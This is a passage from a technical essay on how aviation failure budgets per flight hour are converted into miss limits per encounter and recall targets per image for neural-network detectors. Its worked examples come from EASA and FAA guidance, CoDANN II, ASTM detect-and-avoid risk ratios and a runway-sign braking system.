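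How hard such a monitor is to build depends on the network's inputs. Dalla Corte describes a helicopter system whose inputs are a few flight measurements, and ordinary software can check that each one is within its range, such as 120 to 160 knots for ground speed. Nobody can write a similar list of permitted ranges for the pixels of a camera image.

### Inputs that change over time

If an airport replaces its lamps, repaints its signs or builds a terminal behind them, the images change, and so does the network's failure probability, even though the network stays the same. Pai acknowledges this and treats the probability as constant only while the mix of inputs is stable. Engineers should therefore apply a failure budget only for as long as they can expect stable conditions.

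A changing error probability does not by itself exclude a learned component's errors from the fault tree. The FAA's budgets are averages over the life of a fleet, and engineers also treat hardware failure rates as constant only until parts begin to wear out.

The comparison with wear is limited because pumps wear out at different times on different aircraft, whereas a new sign design could cause every aircraft with the same network to start missing signs on the same day. The average error rate over the fleet's life might still be acceptable if the manufacturer found and corrected the problem quickly. To do that, the manufacturer must collect errors from service and compare their rate with the assumed probability. Europe's regulator has proposed a continuous safety assessment for this purpose, in which the manufacturer checks during service that the original guarantees still hold.

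### Whether ordinary software should have a number too

Pai's formula is not specific to neural networks. A conventional program that fails every 29 February has a systematic error, but that date is only one day in 1,461, so the probability of failure is about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per day. If we can derive a network's failure probability from how often certain inputs occur, we can do the same for any program.

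Pai does not answer this objection directly, but mentions related work on the reliability of neural networks that borrows two ideas from research on ordinary software. These are the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, and the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a program fails when called on. Software engineers have long had the concepts needed to give programs a failure probability, even though aviation standards do not use them.

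The better reason for treating networks differently from ordinary software is that, in practice, an error probability for ordinary software would usually be either zero or a guess. Once developers know about the 29 February error, they will correct it and its probability will drop to zero. Nobody knows how often the errors that haven't been found occur.

A network's developers, by contrast, expect it to be wrong on some inputs and put it into service anyway. They often cannot correct one wrong answer without changing other answers, because all of them depend on the same learned parameters. Paul and colleagues describe a wrong answer to an unfamiliar but normal input as acceptable behaviour for such a model, although they still count it as a failure of the component if it could contribute to a failure of the aircraft. The share of wrong answers is therefore a lasting, measurable property of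 the product, much like a pump's failure rate.

This reason is strongest when errors are common. A network that misses one sign image in ten will produce plenty of errors in any reasonable test, but if its errors were as rare as one in ten million, developers would know little more about them than about the undiscovered errors in ordinary software. Pai's example involves a failure condition of minor severity, where the budget is loosest and the approach is easiest to defend.

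A learned component still needs a development assurance level even if the fault tree includes an error probability for its network. The code that resizes the images, runs the network and applies the confirmation rule is ordinary software and can contain bugs. A complete assessment would include a failure rate for the component's hardware, an assurance level for its development and an error probability for the trained model.

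### Fixing accuracy limits by severity

Engineers could also skip the fault tree and assign an accuracy limit directly to each severity class, as they already do with development assurance levels. Dalla Corte proposes this for regression, in which a network predicts a quantity instead of choosing between categories. Dalla Corte's thesis is a joint project with the helicopter division of the Italian manufacturer Leonardo.

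The example is an advisory system that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. Its network takes the last 12 seconds of flight data and predicts how much the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next 10 seconds. The system then shows the pilots a suggested correction. Dalla Corte classes misleading guidance as a major failure condition.

The measure of accuracy is the exceedance rate, the share of test outputs whose error is larger than a chosen threshold. Dalla Corte treats each such error as a failure, so the exceedance rate also estimates the network's failure probability per input. The limits for each severity class appear below next to the usual probability limits for airliners and large helicopters.

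| Severity class | Limit per flight hour | Exceedance rate overall | Exceedance rate in difficult subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 10% − ε | 15% |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 5% − ε | 7.5% |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 3% − ε | 4.5% |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1% − ε | 1.5% |

The margin ε allows for the network doing worse in service than in the test. Developers must choose ε so that there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the true failure probability differs from the test result by more than ε. If the margin is 1%, a network whose failure would be major may have an exceedance rate of at most 4% in the test. The limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures are provisional.

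Difficult subsets have a separate limit because a good average can hide poor results in rare conditions. Dalla Corte illustrates this with six combinations of light and visibility. The exceedance rate is 0.3% by day with good visibility and 4.8% at night with visibility below one kilometre. Weighted by the number of samples, the overall rate is only about 0.8%, because 96 of the 7,284 samples come from the worst combination. Under one of the proposed rules, developers apply the 7.5% limit to the subsets with the highest exceedance rates. If a subset fails, they must improve the network or exclude those conditions from its operational design domain.

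The percentages mean little without the error threshold. For the helicopter system, Dalla Corte starts from a navigation standard of 0.3 nautical miles and derives a tolerance of 0.2 nautical miles, or about 370 metres, in each direction. At 120 to 160 knots the helicopter covers roughly 620 to 820 metres in ten seconds, so a prediction could be wrong by about half the distance flown and still count as correct. A network that meets the 5% limit with this threshold might do little to help a helicopter line up with a runway.

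Such limits are useful mainly because a manufacturer can give them to a supplier before the rest of the system exists. Their weakness is that they come from a judgement about what networks can achieve. Dalla Corte calls them ambitious but realistic, and adds that they have to work with monitors, fallback functions and human oversight. In the cooling system, engineers also considered what suppliers could deliver, but they then added up the results and compared the total with the budget. The thesis has no such check. It sets a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for hardware failures that cause misleading guidance, which uses the entire budget for a major failure condition and leaves nothing for the network's own errors.

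Dalla Corte says the exceedance rate may also not be a valid safety measure for predicting boxes around objects, which is what object detectors do. Fixed limits for each severity level could still apply, but to missed objects instead of large numerical errors.

### From a share of errors to a rate per flight hour

In a closing chapter on future work, Dalla Corte does sketch a connection between the exceedance rate and a probability per flight hour. It begins with the failure probability p for one input and the number N of outputs in an hour. What follows depends on how many large errors it takes to cause a failure:

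- If one is enough, the probability of failure in an hour is 1 − (1 − p)^N.
- If it takes k in a row, the probability is approximately (N ÷ k) × p^k.
- If it takes at least m within a certain time window, engineers calculate the probability for one window with the binomial formula and multiply it by N.

The choice between these cases matters enormously. Suppose the helicopter's network produces five outputs per second, or 18,000 per hour, and p is 5%. There will be about 900 large errors per hour. If a single one causes a failure, failure within the hour is practically certain, and p would have to fall to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to meet the limit of 10⁻⁵. If it takes seven in a row, which is 1.4 seconds of bad guidance, the formula gives

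(18,000 ÷ 7) × 0.05⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour,

which is within the limit. (The formula divides the hour into separate blocks of seven and misses runs that cross from one block into the next. Counting those as well gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, slightly over the limit.)

If failure takes seven errors in a row, the fixed percentages look reasonable. Halving p divides p⁷ by 128, so lowering the limit from 10% to 5% reduces the probability of failure by about as much as the failure budget shrinks from minor to major. Dalla Corte does not justify the limits this way, and the reductions would no longer match if failure took a different number of errors.

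The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is very unlikely here. Each input contains 60 readings from the last 12 seconds. If the network produces an output after every new reading, consecutive inputs share 59 of their 60 readings, and a large error in one output will probably recur in the next. Dalla Corte recognises the problem and leaves the conversion out of the thesis's main proposal because it relies on strong assumptions. He also questions whether limits written for hardware are appropriate for learned components.

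Fixed percentages therefore do not avoid the difficulties of the fault tree. To judge whether 5% is safe enough, one must know how many errors cause a failure and how they cluster, just as one must to derive a target from a budget.

### Where regulators and standards bodies stand in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in asking for a link between accuracy and failure budgets. Its guidance is a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a human decision-maker, and Level 2 systems, which can act on their own but let a human override them. It does not cover Level 3 systems, which have full authority.

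Dalla Corte reproduces the paper's objective for safety assessment and the nine ways EASA expects applicants to meet it. In a numerical safety assessment, the performance metrics should provide "a conservative estimation of the probability of occurrence" of the component's failure modes. Applicants should also allow for the difference between test results and performance in service, and remember that the resulting error figures are averages. EASA thus departs from the convention for ordinary software by letting measured model errors enter the numerical assessment.

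EASA also suggests an order of work, in which applicants first define the component's inputs, outputs and failure modes, choose metrics with provisional thresholds, and work out how those metrics translate into a failure probability. They then add a margin for generalization, examine how the software after the network changes the result, study the cases with large errors, and write the final safety requirements. The suggested steps don't include a formula for translating metrics into a probability, which Pai's method is an attempt to supply.

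Dalla Corte reports that the most severe class the concept paper currently allows is major. Manufacturers of conventional systems can sometimes justify a lower assurance level by adding redundancy or monitoring, but EASA does not yet allow this for learned components.

The concept paper is preparatory guidance, and EASA has begun to replace it with formal rules. EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Like the concept paper, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).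 Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards such specific requirements. In a paper for a 2026 regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA still lists "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment" as part of AI assurance.

The industry standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning is late. SAE's G-34 committee and Working Group 114 of EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, have worked on it together since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In a presentation that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December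 2026, and the supporting information and use cases as planned for June 2027.

Pai reports that parts of the fault-tree method have informed the committees' work, and that the committees include aviation regulators. This shows interest in the method but not acceptance. Until SAE and EUROCAE publish the standard, a manufacturer cannot cite the method as an agreed way to turn a failure budget into a recall target.

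In FAA-sponsored research, Paul and colleagues take a different approach based on the Overarching Properties, three general claims that a developer must support with evidence. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what users need. Correctness means that the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as the basis for an alternative way to approve software that existing standards cannot cover. The report by Paul and colleagues, published in July 2026, states that it is not FAA policy.

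The engineers assume that their runway alignment system has catastrophic failure conditions to give their arguments a demanding test. This is two classes beyond what EASA's concept paper allows. The assumption does not mean that the FAA would approve such a system. The design uses three cameras, each with its own network. If all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management system must announce a failure. Developers must also vary the training data to cover known disturbances.

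None of these requirements limits how often a network may be wrong. One of the open questions Paul and colleagues list is how engineers can quantify failure probabilities for AI models, as they do for traditional sensors, in order to write suitable requirements.

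## From a limit per flight hour to a limit per encounter

A failure rate per hour describes a coolant pump well because the pump can fail at any moment of a flight. But a traffic detector can miss an aircraft only when one is present. Its failure budget is still a probability per flight hour, so engineers have to convert the budget into a share of encounters that the detector may miss. An encounter is one occasion when an object that a detector must find is present, such as an approaching aircraft or a runway sign.

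### The conversion formula

Suppose an aircraft has λ encounters per flight hour. The learned component fails to report the object in a fraction m of them, and this fraction is the encounter miss probability. Some misses do no harm, for example because the other aircraft would have passed well clear anyway. If s is the chance that a miss leads to the failure condition, the failure condition occurs at a rate of

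λ × m × s per flight hour.

This rate must not exceed B, the component's share of the failure budget, so

m ≤ B ÷ (λ × s).

B and λ are both rates per flight hour, so the hours cancel and m is a plain probability.

Take an invented aircraft that meets another aircraft once in 1,000 flight hours, so λ = 10⁻³. In one encounter in ten, the two are on course to come dangerously close, so s = 0.1. If the failure condition is hazardous and the component may use the whole budget,

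m ≤ 10⁻⁷ ÷ (10⁻³ × 0.1) = 10⁻³.

The component can miss at most one encounter in 1,000. If the failure condition is catastrophic, the budget is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and the limit is 10⁻⁵, or one encounter in 100,000. If the fault tree allocates only 40% of the budget to the component, both limits fall to 40% of these values.

An error in λ or s changes the limit on m by the same factor. If the aircraft meets others ten times as often as assumed, the limit falls to a tenth of its calculated value. The formula can also give a limit above 1. For a minor failure condition and the same encounters, the limit could be as high as 10, which means that the aircraft would stay within the budget with the detector switched off. Engineers who get such a result should check that they have graded the failure condition correctly before they conclude that any detector is good enough.

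### Finding an encounter rate

The FAA accepts the idea behind λ. When a system protects the aircraft from an event such as a cargo fire or a gust, the FAA wants its reliability to reflect both the probability that the system fails and the probability of the event. The 2024 circular lists event probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification, such as 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for a cargo compartment fire. The list also covers icing, strong winds, rejected take-offs and stalls, but not encounters with other aircraft. A manufacturer would have to propose a figure for those, support it with statistically valid data or service experience, and seek the FAA's agreement early.

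The cargo fire shows how weak a requirement the formula can produce when the event is rare. If an unprotected fire is always catastrophic, then s = 1 and

m ≤ 10⁻⁹ ÷ (3.5 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.03.

Fire protection could fail in 3% of fires and still meet the limit. But the FAA says that when a system without a backup provides this kind of protection, any single failure that disables it should meet the criteria for a major failure condition, however rare fires are.

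Traffic is a harder case than fire because it is much more common. The FAA generally does not accept a catastrophic failure condition that results from a single failure combined with an operational or environmental condition. It makes an exception when the operational or environmental condition is itself extremely remote, with a probability of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less. In the invented example, dangerous encounters occur at 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a thousand times too often for the exception. If a miss counts as a single failure, an autonomous airliner with one detector and no backup would probably be unacceptable even if the detector missed only one encounter in 100,000.

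### Severity with and without a threat

The best public example of a hazard assessment for a learned traffic detector comes from a project that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, ran from July 2020 to May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a forward-facing camera, a neural network that marks aircraft in the images, and a conventional tracker that turns the marks into reports. The system is meant for daytime flight in good visibility. It supplements equipment that relies on radio signals from other aircraft, and it can also find aircraft that send none.

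The assessment covers two uses of the system, advising a pilot and feeding an autonomous flight computer. The table shows the severity classes for losing the function.

| Loss of traffic detection | Pilot aboard | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Announced, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unannounced, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Unannounced, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

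(With a pilot aboard, the assessment has a single entry for announced loss and does not split it by threat.)

A single missed aircraft fits better under misleading output that nobody notices than under total loss of the function, because the system may otherwise be working well. For aircraft with a pilot aboard, Cima and colleagues class such output as major when there is no threat and hazardous when there is one, the same as for unannounced loss. For autonomous aircraft, they class misleading detection as catastrophic.

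The formula's two results correspond to the bottom row. The proposed aircraft include rotorcraft, electric air taxis and the heaviest class of small aeroplane, which has the same limits as an airliner for hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions. At the invented encounter rate, the detector would therefore be allowed to miss one encounter in 1,000 with a pilot aboard and one in 100,000 without.

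Engineers could check such figures against a fault tree, but EASA and Daedalean withheld theirs from the public version of the report for confidentiality, along with the analysis of how the network's errors pass through the tracker. Outsiders can see the severity classes but not the project's requirements for the network.

### Counting the rarity of threats twice

The severity class is lower without a threat because something else still has to go wrong. For the autonomous aircraft, Cima and colleagues classify unannounced loss without a threat as hazardous because the aircraft is one external event away from a catastrophe. The lower class already accounts for the usual absence of another aircraft.

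The encounter rate in the formula gives the same credit. An engineer who takes the budget from the row without a threat and then divides by the rate of threats has used it twice. With a pilot aboard, the mistaken calculation is

m ≤ 10⁻⁵ ÷ (10⁻³ × 0.1) = 0.1.

The detector could miss one encounter in ten, when the correct limit is one in 1,000. The same mistake on the autonomous aircraft would also loosen the limit a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. To avoid this, engineers should write out the failure condition in full. If the condition includes the presence of another aircraft, its probability includes the encounter rate, λ. If it describes only the state of the detector, the budget applies directly to that state and λ is not used.

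The rows without a threat still matter for a learned component because they set a much stricter limit on long periods in which it detects nothing. Suppose a patch of haze leaves the detector unable to find anything for half an hour, and no monitor notices. The function is arguably lost without warning, whether or not another aircraft is near. With a pilot aboard, the row without a threat allows this only once in 100,000 flight hours. The row with a threat would, on its own, allow it once in 500 hours, because a dangerous encounter would seldom fall within the half hour.

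### Averages that hide busy airspace

An encounter rate is an average over places with very different traffic. Suppose the invented aircraft spends 90% of its time in quiet airspace, with 2 × 10⁻⁴ encounters per hour, and 10% near a busy airfield, with 8.2 × 10⁻³. The average is still 10⁻³. A detector that misses one encounter in 1,000 meets the limit for hazardous failure conditions on average, but near the airfield the failure condition occurs at 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about eight times the limit.

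The FAA's rule against averaging phase-specific risks over a whole flight may not strictly apply, since traffic can appear at any time. The reasoning behind the rule still applies, because an aircraft at a flying school might do all its flying near the airfield. If the engineers used the busy rate, the limit would fall to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about one missed encounter in 8,000.

The detector may also perform worse where traffic is heavy, perhaps because aircraft near an airfield often appear against buildings rather than sky. Suppose it misses 5 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters in quiet airspace and 2 × 10⁻³ near the airfield. Since 82% of the encounters happen near the airfield, the average weighted by encounters is 1.7 × 10⁻³, which is over the limit. Weighting by flying time instead would give 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, which would appear acceptable. The formula uses the average weighted by encounters, so a test set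 should contain encounters in the proportions in which aircraft will meet them, not images in proportion to hours flown.

### How much credit the pilot can have

A pilot who looks out of the window may see the aircraft that the detector missed. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to assign probabilities to crew errors, so its circular gives little support for including this in s with a figure such as one overlooked aircraft in ten. A manufacturer can take credit for a crew action, and assume that the crew performs it correctly, if the crew would recognise the problem, have time to respond, and need no exceptional skill or strength. If these conditions do not hold, the manufacturer should change the task or the system.

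A missed aircraft fits this scheme badly because the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that the system provides the indication the crew is supposed to respond to, and a detector that misses an aircraft gives no indication. The pilot has to find the aircraft unprompted. Cima and colleagues assume that pilots will stay as alert as they were before they had the system. If pilots instead come to rely on the display, some of the credit no longer applies.

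Their severity classes already account for the pilot. An unannounced loss with a threat present is catastrophic on the autonomous aircraft but only hazardous with a pilot aboard, because the crew may notice in time and recover. This change of class loosens the budget from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. In terms of collisions, that is like assuming the pilot resolves 99 of every 100 dangerous encounters the detector misses. An engineer who starts from the hazardous budget and also includes the pilot in s counts the pilot twice.

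Simulations suggest that 99 in 100 is generous. In *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023) simulated pairs of crewed aircraft whose pilots had to see and avoid each other. Depending on the visibility and how effectively the pilots searched, between 0.4% and 24% of the near midair collisions that would have happened without visual avoidance still happened. A near midair collision usually means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The assumed 1% is close to the low end of this range, although both pilots in the simulation could manoeuvre.

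Real pilots probably do worse than the simulated ones. The model of how people spot aircraft comes from flight tests whose participants may have searched harder than pilots usually do, and the simulated pilots took their manoeuvres from an algorithm that knew the other aircraft's exact position and speed. Underhill and colleagues therefore consider their results too favourable to humans. The FAA has funded a newer study, run by the university research alliance ASSURE, of how well private and other general aviation pilots see and avoid traffic. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* explains that the older models need modernising. ASSURE updated the study's final report in October 2025 with a notice that FAA review was still pending.

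There is another problem even if the figure for pilots is right on average. The formula needs the chance that the pilot overlooks an aircraft *given that the detector has missed it*, and both depend on being able to see. Suppose pilots overlook 10% of aircraft in clear air and 60% in haze, and that 10% of encounters happen in haze. On average they overlook 15%. If 80% of the detector's misses occur in haze, however, the pilots overlook

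0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%

of the aircraft that the detector misses. An engineer who used 15% would set the limit more than three times too high. The FAA makes the same point about external conditions in general, and asks manufacturers to show that they are independent of the system's failures or to account for the dependence.

### Limits per approach

A runway detector doesn't require an estimate of λ because every landing involves a runway. The FAA usually assigns a probability of 1 to conditions for which the aircraft is designed, and an approach is clearly one of them. A few flights include a second approach after a go-around, but the FAA's figure for go-arounds is only 7 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, so they hardly change the number of approaches.

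If the limit is per approach and each approach is one encounter, the formula reduces to m ≤ B ÷ s. The hazard table by Durand and colleagues gives a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach, so with s = 1 the detector may miss the runway on at most one approach in 10,000. Using a smaller s because the aircraft also has satellite and radio guidance would loosen the limit, but this would again be double counting if the assessors chose the major class because of that guidance.

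Durand and colleagues' example also shows how easily the unit can change between setting a limit and testing against it. They simulated a detector at various distances from the runway and angles of descent, and estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³. (They stopped the estimation early to illustrate what a developer might do after a failed test.) This is 58 times the limit, and one of their remedies is to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. However, each simulated test covers a single point on an approach, so the result is the chance of failure at a random point, whereas the limit applies to the whole approach. A detector that often fails at four miles but always succeeds at one mile might find the runway on every approach, as long as one mile is early enough.

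### Risk ratios

Standards for collision avoidance commonly use a relative measure, the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near midair collision with the system) ÷ P(near midair collision without it).

Both probabilities are for the same set of encounters. The risk ratio is 1 for a system that does nothing and 0 for one that prevents every near collision without causing new ones. The 2020 edition of ASTM International's standard F3442 set a maximum of 0.30 for small drones that meet crewed aircraft not broadcasting their position. The drone's system must therefore reduce near collisions by at least 70%.

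The ratio does not include the number of encounters per hour. Underhill and colleagues see this as both a legal and a practical advantage. Pilots have to avoid other aircraft however rarely they meet them, so the researchers argue that safety requirements should not rest on estimated encounter rates alone.

A risk ratio sets a ceiling on missed detections because a drone cannot avoid an aircraft that it has not detected. Let m be the share of would-be near collisions in which detection fails or comes too late. Let u be the share of the others in which the drone detects the aircraft but does not avoid it. Let i be the number of near collisions that the drone's own manoeuvres cause, as a fraction of those that would have happened without the system. If only the drone manoeuvres, then

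risk ratio = m + (1 − m) × u + i.

With perfect avoidance, u and i are zero and m can be up to 0.30. If avoidance fails in 10% of cases and causes another 5%, m can be at most 0.17, or about one encounter in six. The detector's limit therefore depends on the rest of the system.

Even 0.17 is far looser than the earlier limits of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. One reason is that most near collisions don't end in contact, especially when one aircraft is small. Underhill and colleagues use estimates that between 0.06% and 0.1% of near midair collisions between a small drone and a crewed aircraft end in contact, compared with 2.5% for two crewed aircraft. If the invented rate of 10⁻⁴ dangerous encounters per flight hour applied to a drone, and all of them would become near collisions without avoidance, a risk ratio of 0.30 would give about 2 to 3 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour. This is still 20 to 30 times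 the catastrophic limit for an airliner.

The other reason is that the benchmark is human performance. At the same invented rate, the simulated pairs of crewed aircraft would collide between 10⁻⁸ and 6 × 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour, so they would not meet the airliner limit either. Underhill and colleagues conclude that a drone meeting the 0.30 requirement would be at least as safe as today's encounters between crewed aircraft. Their best simulated pilots did better than the drone, so the conclusion depends on real pilots being worse than simulated ones. A risk ratio of 0.30 also can't carry over unchanged to an air taxi, which is larger and so more likely to hit the other aircraft in a near collision.

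The figure of 0.30 should be cited with its year. The current edition is F3442-25, from March 2025, and its public summary, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), gives the scope but not the numerical thresholds. The edition covers drones up to 25 feet (8 metres) across and slower than 100 knots, and it assumes that they meet crewed aircraft no more than once in four days on average. For a drone that flew around the clock, this would be about 10⁻² encounters per flight hour. The standard therefore still relies on an encounter rate as a condition of use. The thresholds may also change. In July 2025 ASTM opened a work item, *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), which lists "Refining the Risk Ratios" as its first task. The research to be reviewed includes the simulation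 by Underhill and colleagues.

A risk ratio depends on the mix of encounters, though not on their number. After flight tests of three sensors, NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) concluded that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment. A fast aircraft approaching head-on leaves less time for detection than a slow one that the drone is overtaking. The same detector could therefore meet a risk ratio limit of 0.30 over farmland but exceed it near an airfield used by faster aircraft.

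## From a limit per encounter to recall per image

Machine-learning engineers measure a network's recall one image at a time, so they need to convert the limit on missed encounters into a per-image target. The confirmation rule links the two because it sets how many images of an object the network can miss before the whole component fails to report the object.

The braking system that warns of No Entry signs is the only published case of deriving a recall figure from a failure budget. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) first assessed it in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. Pai then corrected parts of their fault tree and replaced their calculation.

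### The camera, the network and the alert

The braking system's predecessor is a runway sign classifier from an overlapping team. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions. The first only shows signs to the pilots and needs development assurance level D. The second can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking, for example when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, and needs level C. The third, for fully autonomous taxiing, would need level A or B. The braking system resembles the level C version, but Pai analyses only its alert, whose failures are minor.

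An undated presentation by Schumann, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, lists the classifier's requirements, including a forward-facing camera that takes at least ten images per second, a delay of no more than 500 milliseconds, and a precision of at least 95%. The network, from the YOLO ("you only look once") family, finds and labels objects in a single pass over each 128 × 128 pixel colour image. Schumann does not derive the 95% from a failure budget, and a precision target does not limit missed signs.

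In the braking system, the video goes through five steps:

1. Pre-processing software converts the video into images like those the network saw in training.
2. The network produces a detection or a non-detection for each image.
3. The confirmation rule confirms or rejects a sign.
4. The emergency braking controller receives the confirmation and sends an alert or a braking command.
5. The flight warning system alerts the crew.

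Pai treats the first three steps as the learned component, whereas the 2024 paper placed the confirmation rule in the controller. Because Pai includes the rule in the component, the component's budget applies to whole signs, and the network's target must be derived from that budget.

At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the 1.2 seconds available allow only 12 images. At a slower 10 metres per second (about 19 knots), the pilot's reaction and the braking take up only 38 of the 85 metres, which leaves 4.7 seconds, or about 46 images. Using 12 images for every encounter is therefore cautious, since the failure budget is an average over all taxiing. But if the braking system had the full half-second delay that the classifier's requirements allow, a fast-taxiing aircraft would have time for only about seven images.

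### The revised fault tree

The 2024 hazard assessment listed two failure conditions, loss and malfunction of the alert. It counted only a false alert as a malfunction, and its fault tree classified a missing alert as a loss. Pai considers this a mistake because the braking and warning systems can both be working normally when the network misses a sign. The revised tree classifies missing and false alerts as two forms of the same malfunction.

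The correction does not change the budget here because both failure conditions are minor and have the same limit, 10⁻³ per flight hour. It could matter a lot in other systems. If assessors had classed an unnoticed malfunction as major and a loss as minor, the 2024 tree would have given the network a budget a hundred times too large.

Pai keeps the earlier figures of 10⁻³ for the top event and 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the learned component. If both figures are in the same unit, the component uses 40% of the budget and leaves 6 × 10⁻⁴ for faults in the warning system and other hardware failures.

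### The missing unit

The top event's limit is per flight hour, but Pai gives the component's share as 4 × 10⁻⁴ *per flight*. Pai then halves this share, citing an average of two No Entry signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. The rest of the derivation uses the resulting limit, 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Halving makes sense if the share really is per flight:

4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight ÷ 2 signs per flight = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

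However, the four hours then have no role. They would matter if the share were per flight hour, like the limit it comes from:

4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour × 4 hours ÷ 2 signs = 8 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

This is four times the published limit. The FAA's one-hour rule for phase-specific functions could reconcile the figures, because it makes 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight and 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour the same limit. Pai does not give this reason.

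The unit of the result is also unclear. Pai gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ as a limit per flight in some places and per taxi operation in others. A flight normally has two taxi operations, one before take-off and one after landing. With one sign in each, "per taxi operation" means per sign, which fits the calculation. If 2 × 10⁻⁴ covered the whole flight, the limit per sign would be half that, 10⁻⁴.

The most natural reading is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, so the component may miss at most one sign in 5,000. This is the encounter miss probability m in the previous conversion formula, assuming every miss causes the failure condition (s = 1).

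### From 12 images to one sign

Pai chooses a confirmation rule that requires at least 6 detections in 12 images. The component therefore overlooks a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and suppose that p is the same for every image and that the misses are independent. (Successive video images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges.) The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, and the encounter miss probability is

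m = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are misses. This is the exact formula for a voting gate, with 12 images in place of redundant channels.

For p = 0.1, the terms are:

| Images missed | Ways to choose them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 or more | 299 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
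| Total | | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The component misses one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the rate the budget allows. Raising p to about 0.124 increases m to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which just meets the limit.

Pai uses both values. The network's generalization error, its true long-run share of missed sign images, must not exceed 0.124. In tests, the network may miss at most 0.1 of the images with a sign, so its measured recall must be at least 0.9. The gap of 0.024 leaves room for the network to do worse in service than in the test and affects how many test images the developers need.

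Another of Pai's requirements does not follow from the budget. It sets the "tolerable miss ratio", the largest allowable proportion of misses in a set of 12 images, at 0.187. Pai adds the mean number of misses at p = 0.1 (1.2) to the standard deviation (1.04) and divides by 12. Applied to each set of images, the limit allows two misses but not three, although the confirmation rule tolerates six. A network with a recall of exactly 0.9 would exceed the limit at about 11% of signs while still meeting the failure budget easily. The ratio might be useful as a warning level for monitoring the network in service, but as a strict requirement it is far tighter than safety requires.

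### Why the recall target barely moves

The encounter miss probability m is very sensitive to p because the system misses a sign only if the network misses at least seven images. If the network misses 5% of images instead of 10%, m falls about a hundredfold, to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. If it misses 20%, m rises to 3.9 × 10⁻³, almost 20 times the limit.

For the same reason, large changes in the budget have little effect on the recall target. The three possible readings of the units give these targets for the 6-of-12 rule:

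| Reading of the budget | Limit per sign | Highest miss probability per image | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 11.1% | 88.9% |

A recall of 0.9 is enough under all three. The published derivation confuses units, but the final requirement still holds.

The severity class also has little effect on the required recall. Suppose the system had to brake without the pilot's help and assessors classed its failure as major, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. With the same shares and number of signs, the limit per sign would be 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the lowest acceptable recall would rise from 87.6% to 93.9%. It would be 96.9% for a hazardous failure condition and 98.4% for a catastrophic one.

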